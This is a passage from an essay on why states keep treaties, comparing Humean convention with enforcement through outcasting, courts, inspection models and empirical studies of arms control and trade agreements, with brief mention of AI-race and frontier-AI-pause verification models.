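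Dworkin could reply that democracies already limit what majorities may do, through constitutions and courts, and that these limits make them more legitimate. He also called the duty prima facie, so a government could sometimes have good enough reasons not to follow it. But Chilton is right that Dworkin does not say what should happen when citizens' wishes and international obligations conflict.

Chilton also objects that Dworkin treats shared dangers as prisoner's dilemmas. Some states may gain from a warmer climate, and Chilton suggests Russia and Canada as examples. If a state does gain, its government cannot owe it to its citizens to join a climate agreement on the ground that they would benefit. It might have a duty to foreigners to join, or other states might pay it to, but Dworkin's argument begins with what a government owes its own people.

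Finally, Chilton warns that states might become afraid to sign treaties if courts read them as broadly as Dworkin wanted. For example, if the International Court of Justice decided that an existing treaty forbade solitary confinement, American negotiators would probably resist even weak wording in the next one. Hume would probably have taken this objection seriously, since he thought the rules of promising should keep promises useful.

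### Shutting violators out

Posner and Dworkin disagree about whether states have a duty to obey international law. An older objection is that it is not really law, because nobody enforces it. In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) answer that critics wrongly assume law can be enforced only as modern states do it, with police and prisons. Medieval Iceland had laws but no king or police to enforce them. When its assembly, the Allthing, outlawed a man, other Icelanders carried out the sentence, mainly by refusing to deal with him. Hathaway and Shapiro call this outcasting, which means denying rule-breakers the benefits of cooperation and membership.

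The Universal Postal Union, founded by treaty in 1874, uses outcasting. Members deliver each other's mail, treat foreign letters like domestic ones, and let letters between other countries pass through their territory. Suppose state A blocks letters going from B to C. Under the postal convention of 1947, any member could then stop postal service with A after giving notice by telegraph, even if A had never blocked that member's letters. If blocking the letters saved A 2 units a year, and exchanging mail with each of 50 partners was worth 1 unit a year to it, A would be worse off once three partners stopped carrying its mail, and none of them would have to use force.

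The WTO adds a judge. A state that thinks another has broken the trade rules must first bring a case. If it wins and the other state still does not comply, the winner may withdraw trade benefits up to a level the WTO approves. Requiring a ruling first helps prevent states from using a supposed breach as an excuse to protect their own industries, and slows retaliation that might otherwise turn into a trade war.

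This procedure works much better for strong states than for weak ones. Antigua won a case against the United States over restrictions on internet gambling, and an arbitrator allowed it to suspend obligations worth up to $21 million a year under the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. By 2011 Antigua had not used this right. It bought 58.2 per cent of its imports from the United States in 2007 and depended on it for regional security, so it had far more to lose from a quarrel. The WTO also cannot expel a powerful member. Howse (2026) notes that the WTO's charter has no provision for expulsion, so removing the United States would breach international law.

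Hathaway and Shapiro admit that outcasting also depends on detecting breaches, and that it does little to a country like Myanmar under its generals, which had already cut itself off from most cooperation. Sometimes there is no suitable benefit to withdraw. If a government tortures its citizens, other governments cannot respond by torturing their own. The Council of Europe addresses this by threatening persistent violators with the loss of membership and its benefits.

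Opinio Juris' *Comment on Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro Outcasting* (2011) objects that outcasting gets its power from states' dependence on each other, not from benefits that the law creates. This is mostly right, and Hume would have expected it, but a treaty can determine how states use that dependence. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, let its parties trade certain ozone-depleting chemicals only with each other, which made that trade a privilege the parties could take away.

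Outcasting helps the enforcement view explain why states keep so many treaties without an international police force. They may fear that others would detect a breach and exclude them as a penalty. If so, many treaties that seemed to rely on good faith have always had a means of enforcement.

But outcasting works only if the other states carry it out. Sometimes those who take part lose nothing by it. In Sugden's Mutual Aid Game, workers keep their money when they refuse to help a sick colleague who has lost his good standing. Trade sanctions, however, also hurt the states that impose them, so each would prefer to leave the job to others. The Security Council dealt with this problem in 1992 by ordering all states to impose sanctions on Libya, which it suspected of involvement in the bombing of two airliners. Libya eventually surrendered the suspects in one of the attacks, although no world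 police force had made the other states obey the Council's order.

States may have obeyed because they feared sanctions themselves, but then somebody would have to impose those sanctions too. At some point, states must be doing their part because they value the system and expect others to do theirs, which is how a convention works. Outcasting therefore fits the conventionalist account better than the enforcement view. In Hume's account of promising, the penalty for breaking a promise is losing other people's trust, and outcasting is an organised form of that penalty. The enforcement view is still right that many states would cheat without the penalty.

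*Outcasting, Globalization, and the Emergence of International Law* (2012) brings the idea even closer to Hume's step from natural to moral obligation. It argues that outcasting and a felt sense of legal obligation have been developing together, each supporting the other, much as they did when the first domestic legal systems emerged. This account is plausible, but the essay calls the process incomplete, and people could shut out violators without feeling any duty to do so.

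Arms treaties are a hard case for outcasting because the main benefit each side can withdraw is its own restraint. Abandoning that restraint is expensive and dangerous, and may come too late to answer a breakout.

### Courts that states cannot refuse

Pavel thinks Hume's account supports a much stronger system of international law than the present one. For Hume, people who gain from simple conventions come to trust each other, which makes more ambitious cooperation possible. Eventually they have an interest in maintaining the whole system, even when a particular rule goes against them. Pavel calls this process dynamic coordination and argues that it applies to states as well.

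In *Response* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2021), her reply to critics of her book, Pavel says that states face a "paradox of commitment", because they can become freer only by accepting limits on their freedom. For example, a state that gives up the right to seize its neighbour's territory can spend less on defending its own if the neighbour does the same.

Pavel wants compulsory courts because a state that has violated another's rights can often refuse to appear before a judge. The two states then return to threats and economic pressure, which favour the stronger side. Pavel points to the European Court of Human Rights as a better model. Its member states cannot refuse its jurisdiction, individuals can bring cases, and a committee of ministers presses governments to carry out its judgments.

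She would go further and adopt a global constitution. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Is a Global Constitutional Order Possible, or Even Desirable?* (2021), it would be a treaty that codified constitutional rules, gave rights to individuals and states, and created institutions to address shared problems and interpret and enforce the rules. Mayerfeld adds that willing states, such as liberal democracies, could start without the rest.

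Hume's theory of government partly supports Pavel. A compulsory court would supply the impartial judge that states lack, even if it had no police, and other states could use its rulings to decide which states to shut out. But Hume's magistrates can also punish, and Pavel needs to show that states now depend on each other enough for the benefits of such courts to outweigh their drawbacks.

Stronger enforcement might also do harm. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan report some evidence from contracts between individuals that the threat of coercion can crowd out the parties' own reasons for keeping an agreement. They suggest the same might happen between states. If so, a court with strong powers could weaken the trust that Pavel's process depends on, although evidence about private contracts is only a rough guide to treaties.

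The philosopher Kristen Hessler argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Why Not Kant?* (2021) that Hume is the wrong foundation for Pavel's project. Hume justifies rules by explaining how they developed and came to serve people's interests. Hessler thinks this creates a bias towards existing rules and against reforms designed and imposed from above, such as a global constitution. She adds that Hume cannot support human rights in the sense Pavel needs. Pavel believes individuals have a value that gives them moral claims on others, while on Hume's account people at most find it useful to treat each other as if they had such value.

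Hessler suggests that Pavel turn to Immanuel Kant, who proposed a federation of free states in *Perpetual Peace*. Pavel replies that Kant cannot explain how international law has grown gradually, and that a world state, which some of his readers think he favoured, would be very hard to control. She grants that Hume might have opposed a global constitution if it departed too far from existing practice. She draws on Hume to defend international law as a project, and on other ideas, including individual rights and the rule of law, to say how it should change.

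Hessler's point about human rights is the stronger of her two objections. Hume thought we owe no justice to creatures too weak to resist us, and the people who most need human rights are often that weak. Pavel accepts that Hume's account is too narrow here, so she adds other principles to it.

The objection about reform is less convincing. Hume describes people deliberately setting up magistrates when they see that they cannot trust themselves to keep the rules, so he does not object in principle to designing institutions. He would ask whether the parties have an interest in accepting one, and many governments seem to think they have no interest in accepting a compulsory court. Fewer than half of UN members have agreed in advance to let the International Court of Justice hear cases against them, and many of those have made exceptions. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council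 that now accepts the court's jurisdiction in this way. The United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s after Nicaragua sued it. A powerful state can often get better terms by bargaining than from a judge, so it has little reason to accept a court even if every other state does.

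## When expecting compliance is enough and when inspection is needed

Powerful states that refuse to let a court judge them have sometimes let a rival's inspectors in. How much inspectors can achieve depends on why a state would cheat. It might fear that the other side is cheating, or it might gain from cheating whatever the other side does. Simple arithmetic shows how much these two cases differ.

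### How confident a state has to be

Suppose states A and B have agreed not to build a weapon. Each assigns a value of 4 to neither building it, 3 to building it alone, 2 to both building it, and 0 to the other building it alone. This is an assurance game. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B complies.

If A complies, it gets 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, for an average of 4p. If A builds, it averages 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Complying is at least as good as building when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p must be at least 2/3.

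A government that sees a 70 per cent chance that the other will comply will therefore comply too, and one that sees a 60 per cent chance will build the weapon, although both would most like to see the treaty kept. The threshold depends on how much A would suffer if it complied and B did not. If being the only state without the weapon were worth −10 instead of 0, A would have to be 92 per cent sure that B would comply.

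Inspections can give a state enough confidence to comply even if they often miss cheating. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be complying or cheating. Inspectors who would detect a secret programme half the time, and would never report one that did not exist, visit B and find nothing. Of 100 states in B's position, all 50 that were complying would pass the inspection, as would 25 of the 50 that were cheating. The chance that B is complying is therefore 50 in 75, or 2/3, which is just enough for A to comply. A second clean inspection would raise it to 80 per cent, if its chance of detecting cheating did not depend on the first. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which treats a race to build superintelligent AI as a problem of this kind, suggests that inspection may matter mainly at the start, until each side's good conduct sustains the other's trust.

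It is harder to be confident that everyone will comply when there are many parties. *Assuring Cooperation* (2010) retells Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who surround a stag. They will all eat well if everyone stays in place, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the stag escapes. With ten hunters and the payoffs above, each needs at least a 2/3 chance that the other nine will all stay, which means being about 96 per cent sure of each one. A treaty that is worthless unless every party keeps it has the same problem.

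The essay also argues that every practical solution to a prisoner's dilemma leaves people in an assurance game. Hobbes's sovereign, for example, is worth fearing only if enough other people fear him too. This is probably not true of every solution, since a state that has destroyed its missile factories will comply for a while whatever it expects other states to do. But the argument applies well to sanctions, which few governments want to impose alone.

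### When each state would rather cheat

Now suppose each state would most like to build the weapon while the other refrains. A state gets T = 5 if it alone breaches, R = 3 if both comply, P = 1 if both breach, and 0 if it alone complies. If the states choose only once, this is a prisoner's dilemma and both build. But suppose they face the same choice every year, with no fixed end.

The discount factor, d, is the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one. At d = 0.9, a payoff of 3 every round forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30, today. The detection probability, q, is the chance that B detects a breach in the round when A commits it. Once B detects a breach, cooperation ends and both states build in every later round.

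1. If A always complies, it gets R/(1 − d).
2. If A cheats once, it gets T now. From the next round it gets P each time if B has found out, and R each time if B has not. Altogether that is worth T + d[qP + (1 − q)R]/(1 − d).
3. Complying is at least as good as cheating when the first amount is no smaller than the second, which simplifies to q ≥ (T − R)(1 − d) / (d(R − P)).

The top of the fraction contains what A gains by cheating, T − R, and the bottom contains what A loses in each round after B finds out, R − P. With the values above and d = 0.9, q has to be at least 0.11. A does no better by cheating until B notices, because A faces the same gamble in every round.

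This result is quite favourable to Hume. Inspectors who catch only one breach in nine are enough to keep A compliant, even without sanctions, because A would lose B's cooperation if caught. But q cannot be zero, since a state that is certain to escape notice does best by cheating, like Hume's sensible knave.

The formula also assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent state. In *Test-then-Punish* (2026), players usually cannot be certain from each other's actions whether someone has departed from the agreed strategy, so they run a statistical test and start punishing once the evidence is strong enough. The test must rarely flag a player who complied, because false alarms make compliance less rewarding. In the example, if inspectors wrongly accuse A in 5 per cent of the rounds when it complies, the chance of catching a real breach has to rise from 11 per cent to about 21 per cent.

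### Breakout

A successful breakout is worth far more than 5. If T is 30 and everything else stays the same, the formula requires q to be at least 1.5, which is impossible because q is a probability. Complying for ever is still worth 30 to A. Even if B is certain to find out, cheating is worth 39, with 30 at once and 9 from the later rounds of joint building.

Punishment can change the outcome. Suppose other states respond to a detected breach with permanent sanctions that lower A's payoff by 6 a round, so that P falls from 1 to −5.

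| | T | P | Detection needed in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary breach | 5 | 1 | 11 per cent |
| Breakout | 30 | 1 | 150 per cent, so impossible |
| Breakout followed by sanctions | 30 | −5 | 37.5 per cent |

Verification raises the chance that others learn of a breach, and enforcement raises the cheat's losses if they do. Even perfect inspection cannot deter A in the second row of the table, and the harshest sanctions would not deter it if nobody could detect the breach. Between these extremes, one can partly make up for the other. If sanctions lowered P to −50, a 6 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter A.

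The 37.5 per cent figure is optimistic, though, because it assumes that the sanctions last forever and that A cannot escape them. A state that has just gained a decisive weapon may be able to frighten the others into lifting the sanctions.

Deterrence also depends on how much a state values the future. If A gave the next round a weight of 0.95 instead of 0.9, a 71 per cent chance of detection would deter the breakout without any sanctions. A government that expects to fall within the year gives future rounds little weight, so it is much harder to deter.

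Inspectors can also do more against a breakout if they catch it early. Suppose they have some chance of discovering A's preparations in time for B to start building too. If they do, A gets 1 in that round instead of 30. If they miss the preparations, the breakout succeeds and everybody sees it. In this example, A does better to comply if the chance of early discovery is at least 31 per cent, though even certain discovery after the breakout would not deter it. B must still be ready to act on the warning.

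In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) analyses a similar game in which two rival countries agree to pause frontier AI development. In Gan's example, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2, and an open race 1. If a country detects its rival's cheating in time, it resumes development and both return to the open race. A 32 per cent chance of timely detection is then enough to make cheating unattractive. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time, so this level of deterrence gives little assurance to a government that thinks its rival is reckless or likely to miscalculate.

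In Gan's model, the agreement also becomes harder to sustain over time because computing power keeps growing during the pause. A country that is behind could secretly catch up in 12 months at the start, but in less than 6 months two years later. Inspectors then have less time to detect cheating and need closer monitoring, which costs more. After about 19 months, the monitoring needed would cost both countries more than the pause is worth to them. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last about 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. More generally, inspection that was adequate when states signed a treaty can become inadequate even if nobody breaks it.

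### Many states and many rules

Goldsmith and Posner already expressed doubts about cooperation among many states in their 1999 article *A Theory of Customary International Law*. They examined rules on neutrality, diplomatic immunity, the capture of ships in wartime and maritime jurisdiction, and concluded that most merely reflected coincidences of interest.

Norman and Trachtman replied in *The Customary International Law Game* (2005) with a model in which any number of states play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If one state cheats another, only the victim retaliates, and only against the cheat. States comply if they are patient enough. Under the harshest response, in which the victim never cooperates with the cheat again, a state complies when d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is the condition derived above with q = 1, solved for d. The threshold is 1/2 for the ordinary breach and about 0.93 for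 the breakout. Norman and Trachtman's discount factor includes the chance of another round, so a patient government may still cheat if it expects the relationship to end soon.

In their main numerical example, each of n states gets 6/n if all comply and 4/n if none does, while a state that cheats alone gets 4. With two states, the discount factor must be at least 1/2 to sustain compliance. With four, each state's share of the benefits is smaller but a lone cheat still gets 4, so the minimum rises to 5/6. Goldsmith and Posner would expect this result, but it depends on the assumption that shares shrink as states join. Each state that adopts a common technical standard makes it more useful to the others, and a state that departs from it gains less. In such cases, having more parties may make a rule easier to sustain.

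Norman and Trachtman also show how other dealings can support a rule that would fail by itself. Suppose each of the four states also has a separate agreement with one of the others, and breaking either agreement ends cooperation on both. The threshold drops from 5/6 to 7/10. If each state has two such agreements, it drops to 9/14, or about 0.64. A state that would cheat on the large agreement if it were the only one may keep it to protect the smaller ones.

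Frequent contact also helps sustain compliance, as Adam Smith observed of merchants who make twenty contracts a day. If the four states deal with each other monthly, they need a monthly discount factor of 5/6, which is equivalent to a quarterly factor of only about 0.58.

A threat to end cooperation forever is hard to believe, because both sides would gain by resuming cooperation after a violation. Norman and Trachtman therefore also consider "penance", in which the cheat has to comply for one round while its victim does not, and cooperation then resumes. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used above, penance requires a discount factor of at least 2/3 instead of 1/2. Penance cannot deter the breakout, because the loss from one bad round is small compared with a gain of 30. The International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility are somewhat similar, in that they allow an injured state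 to retaliate only to make the other state stop and repair the damage, and only in proportion to the injury.

Norman and Trachtman acknowledge that their model shows only that customary law could influence states, not how often it does. They assume that everyone knows who has complied. This is reasonable for many customary rules, because a government will almost certainly notice if someone seizes its embassy or annexes its territory. It is much less reasonable for rules that a state could break in a secret laboratory. They also find that cooperation is unlikely when the victims are too weak to hurt the state that cheats, unless someone organises a wider response. Linking rules works only if a breach in one area endangers cooperation in the others, which may not happen when separate ministries deal with trade and arms.

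### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Governments could raise the chance of detection by hiring more inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main drawback is usually what the inspectors would learn about the state they inspect, and that their wages and equipment are trivial by comparison.

States spent about 2.2 per cent of world output on their armed forces in 2016, and rivals could often save money by agreeing to arm less. A state could dispel fears of secret cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, so those fears do not explain why such agreements are rare. But inspectors who check a base for forbidden missiles also learn what other weapons it has and how to attack it.

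In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm and the other monitors it. Inspection has to be intrusive enough to deter the first state from arming secretly, but it must not reveal so much that the second state would rather attack or start an arms race than keep the agreement. As an invented example, suppose that inspectors need at least a 40 per cent chance of catching a breach. If the inspected state can safely allow inspections with up to a 60 per cent chance, a deal is possible. If its other secrets are so close to the weapons that it can allow only 30 per cent, no deal is possible, even though both sides would be better off with one.

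Coe and Vaynman find that if inspection gives away no secrets, some level of it always makes a deal possible, however tempting it is to cheat. This seems to contradict the breakout example, but the two differ mainly in timing. In their model, a round is so short that a state can do little arming before the other side has a chance to notice and respond, whereas in the example A collects its 30 before B can do anything. They show in an appendix that their main results still hold when both states can arm.

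The first case is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the inspectors. The office that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, who lived in some of the palaces that inspectors wanted to search. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

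Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 Iraq war would have been avoided if inspection had not endangered Saddam's regime. That is too confident, since a 1998 American law had already made removing him a policy goal, whatever inspectors found. But the case does show that a state may refuse inspection even when it has nothing forbidden to hide.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships by treaty without any inspectors, because nobody could build a battleship secretly. They failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces. An aircraft factory could switch from civilian to military work, and conscription could expand an army quickly, so only close inspection would have reassured the French. The British refused it, partly because inspectors would have seen how few weapons Britain had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain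 had promised under the Treaty of Locarno to defend France against a German attack, and France might have stopped believing that promise if inspections had revealed Britain's weakness.

The best evidence for the argument comes from the talks that led to the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range land-based missiles. These missiles had mobile launchers, so satellites could miss them. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories on those terms either. In the second round of talks, from 1985, the United States proposed access to only one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Both governments accepted inspections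 once the risk to their secrets seemed small.

But Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power in March 1985, and he wanted an agreement more than his predecessors had. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues in a later book that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader, can itself make arms control possible. The better inspection plan may have been necessary for the treaty without being the main reason for it.

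According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This suggests that the problem is important, but not that it caused all of that spending. Officials who dislike a proposed limit for other reasons may also find it convenient to object that inspectors would be spies.

The theory predicts which limits states will find easiest to agree on. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on freezing their missile forces in 1964 but reached an agreement in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran gave inspectors extensive access to reactors and centrifuge plants but did not provide for monitoring the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. An outside body that reported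 only whether a state had complied could in principle avoid the problem if both sides trusted it and neither could plant spies in it.

Limits are harder to agree on when they cover something that looks like ordinary civilian equipment, because inspectors then have to search more places more closely. This difficulty is widespread. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both military and civilian uses, and that states do not want to give up the civilian benefits.

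### What a conventionalist can accept

A follower of Hume can accept most of this. In the assurance game, inspectors give each state the evidence it needs to expect the others to comply, but each state still complies because it prefers joint restraint.

Hume's account also fits the ordinary repeated dilemma, though less well. In that dilemma, each state would cheat if it were sure of escaping notice, so inspection gives each state a reason to comply as well as reassuring the other side. But the penalty for cheating is still the one Hume described, the loss of a partner's trust, and inspectors only make sure that a breach becomes known.

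The enforcement view is strongest in cases of breakout. If a state holds back only because others would impose sanctions on it, fear of punishment explains its compliance, even if the arrangement is called a convention. The sanctioning states may rely on a convention among themselves, as with outcasting, but that convention deters a would-be cheat only by making the threat of punishment believable.

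Coe and Vaynman's argument raises a different problem for the enforcement view. If a treaty constrains states only as far as inspectors can catch them, and the necessary inspection is too dangerous to allow, then states can limit only things that are hard to hide. On the conventionalist view, a broader agreement may still be possible, because two states that both prefer joint restraint may need less evidence than two that would each like to cheat. But it is difficult to tell these cases apart, as with Russia's offer to keep New START's limits.

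One way to test whether states comply only because of sanctions is to see what happens when other states lose interest in imposing them but inspectors keep working. Two states in an assurance game should go on complying. A state that had refrained from a breakout only because of the sanctions should start building, even though it knows the inspectors will report it.

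## Treaties kept and broken, with and without inspection

The best-known defence of the view that states mostly keep their treaties is *On Compliance* (1993), by the American lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes. They accept that nobody can calculate a rate of compliance. They treat the claim that states generally comply and the opposite claim, that states break their word whenever it benefits them, as rival assumptions. They choose the first because most practitioners rely on it and it helps show how compliance could improve.

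Part of their case is that officials have no time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every rule, so they tend to follow the ones they have, and anyone who wants to break one has to persuade colleagues. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space, and Congress insisted that the tests stay within the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The Pentagon set up a legal unit that checked each planned test against secret rules that no Soviet lawyer ever saw. But Congress was watching and controlled the money, so this is not quite an example of a government keeping a treaty when no one is watching.

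When states fail to comply with a treaty, Chayes and Chayes usually blame unclear wording, lack of capacity, or the time it takes to change an economy. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it limits. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without help. These explanations do not fit the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, a European treaty on air pollution. It is clearly worded and gave its parties enough time, and the more capable governments complied no better than the rest.

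### Easy treaties and hard ones

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that compliance is high because most treaties require little of states. They imagine a school district that cuts its orchestras' rehearsals by 75 per cent, yet whose players make no more mistakes than those in a neighbouring district. This would not prove that rehearsals are useless, because the orchestras may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn. Governments likewise choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect everybody to break.

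A "deep" treaty requires states to act very differently from how they would without it. Downs and colleagues give the example of two countries that would each charge a tariff of 100 per cent if they had no agreement. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if the countries expect cheating to be punished with two rounds of high tariffs. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. Even a threat to end cooperation for ever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the payoffs in the model, but the pattern is what we should expect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

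Early arms control looks shallow by this measure. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement froze land-based missile launchers at the number each side already had or was building. Both sides observed the terms of SALT II for years without ratifying it, but their restraint is much less impressive given that the treaty let them increase their land-based missiles with multiple warheads by 40 per cent and their total nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent.

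The first START treaty of 1991 was deeper, cutting warheads by about 40 per cent, and contained no formal penalties. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so nobody can say what the Soviet Union would have built without the treaty. This is a fair point about 1991 but a less convincing one about the intermediate-range missile treaty of 1987, when few people expected the Soviet Union to collapse. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai concludes instead from their work that some American–Soviet agreements held partly because each side expected punishment for a dramatic breach, even though the texts provided for none.

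Trade agreements are better evidence for their view. Members of the GATT, the old world trade agreement, used authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the WTO and made permission to retaliate almost automatic. In a set of environmental agreements, deeper agreements also tended to have stronger enforcement, with a correlation of 0.74 (1 would be a perfect match). But this correlation cannot show that the deep agreements would have failed without enforcement, because governments that care a lot about a problem may want both deep cuts and strong penalties.

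Downs and colleagues also look at the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, a deep but uninspected agreement on large warships. Rivals could see each other's ships but not weigh them. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent heavier than announced, as was an Italian cruiser. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, although the Americans claimed that another clause allowed the extra weight. Unclear wording might excuse the carriers, but it cannot explain Japan's false figures. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations and did little about the ones it noticed. Even so, the treaty stopped a battleship race for more than a decade.

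### Whether a signature changes anything

The dispute over selection became more precise when political scientists studied monetary commitments. Members that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade with other countries. States can belong to the Fund for decades without accepting this article, so researchers can compare those that have accepted it with those that have not.

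Beth Simmons followed more than a hundred countries over about three decades in a study published in 2000. States that had accepted Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's Articles of Agreement were less likely to restrict current account payments, even after she allowed for differences in their economies and politics. The Fund hardly ever punished states for violations, so Simmons thought that governments were protecting their reputation with investors. States were also more likely to comply if other countries in their region did, as one would expect if compliance were a social convention.

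Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the states that signed might have been the ones already willing to comply. Suppose 50 states like open payments and impose restrictions in 20 per cent of years, while another 50 prefer controls and impose them in 80 per cent of years. If 40 of the first group sign and only 10 of the second, the signers will restrict payments in 32 per cent of years and the others in 68 per cent. Signing would then look very effective even though it had not changed any state's behaviour.

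The Fund encouraged this kind of selection by asking members to remove their restrictions before accepting the article. Von Stein therefore used a statistical model that jointly estimates which states sign and which comply, and that allows for unmeasured causes of both, such as a government's private commitment to free trade. She found that signing itself had little effect on compliance.

Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same journal that a treaty can both select states already willing to comply and make them more likely to do so. They compared signers with non-signers that were similar in measurable ways, and still found that signers restricted payments less. The weakness of this method is that two governments with similar economies may have very different intentions. Von Stein's method accounts for hidden intentions but relies on strong assumptions about how they are distributed,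 which Simmons and Hopkins considered unreliable.

A third approach is to look at governments that inherited a promise they might not have made. In 2009 Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi and Camber Warren studied countries whose governments had moved to the left or right since accepting Article VIII, and found that the commitment still made a difference. This is the best evidence of the three that the promise itself had some influence, because the intentions of the government that signed cannot fully explain what a government with different politics did later. But investors notice a breach of Article VIII quickly and can take their money elsewhere, so this is a much easier test than a secret weapons programme would be.

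### A synthesis of 224 studies

The largest attempt to measure the effects of treaties came from a team in global health. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. The team searched 24,096 records in 11 databases, according to Hoffman's account in Democracy Without Borders. Only 82 studies gave enough detail for the team to combine their results. The team analysed 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with one of the researchers.

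The team sorted the treaties into six fields. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, and the GATT, a trade agreement, with less.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design choice that seemed to help outside trade and finance. Mechanisms for complaints, oversight and transparency made no difference. This seems to strongly support the enforcement view and to count against the view that inspection is enough.

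The published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, lists the enforcement comparison, so the team had at least planned it before seeing the results. But the protocol counts "naming and shaming" as enforcement, along with fines and legal penalties. Public criticism is easy to impose and hurts only a government that cares what others think. Hume would have recognised that harm as a loss of good name, so the finding may support him as much as Hobbes.

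"Transparency" is just as broad a category. Dai stresses how much treaties differ in how they gather information, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with its routine and special inspections, is at one extreme. We can learn little about what inspectors can do at a missile base from an average over many kinds of treaty. The synthesis also includes only treaties with more than two parties, so it leaves out SALT, START, New START and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

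Two other findings fit the enforcement view poorly. According to Nautilus, trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement mechanisms. This may be because a trading partner can always withdraw its own concessions, which fits the contrast that *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* draws between trade and human rights. Effects were also larger when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that the negotiations themselves change people's minds. Another possible explanation is von Stein's problem, that governments sign when they are already about to change course.

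Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also did better, as Hume's example of the neighbours and the meadow would suggest. *Network Context and the Effectiveness of International Agreements*, a later paper, finds that defence cooperation agreements between two states lead to more cooperation when the two have many partners in common. Those partners would presumably hear of a breach, though states that share partners may also have had more reason to cooperate in the first place.

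### Four arms treaties

Statistics are little help with arms control because there have been few important treaties, and they differ in almost every way that matters. States also accept inspectors only where the risk to their other secrets is tolerable, so the inspected treaties are not a fair sample. An uninspected treaty may seem well kept because nobody has checked. In 1978, any count of breaches would have listed the Soviet Union as complying with the ban on biological weapons, although it was secretly developing them.

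| | Interest in the ban | Inspection | Main breach | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Strong in Washington, weak in Moscow | None | Secret Soviet programme | Accusations, but nobody left |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Strong for most members, weak for Syria | Extensive | Syria hid and used weapons | Air strikes, loss of voting rights |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty | Strong in 1987, weak by 2014 | On site until 2001 | Russian cruise missile | The United States withdrew |
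| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Strong for most members | Regular | Iraq and North Korea | Sanctions, bargaining, force |

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it. His advisers thought that germs added little to a nuclear arsenal and that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mainly help weaker countries. The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force in 1975 without inspectors. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

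The Soviet government was one of the convention's three official sponsors and was already expanding its own programme, much of it under the cover of a civilian drug agency. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on it. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed more than 60 people, and officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. The United States accused Moscow of a violation in 1980, but it had no proof until a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

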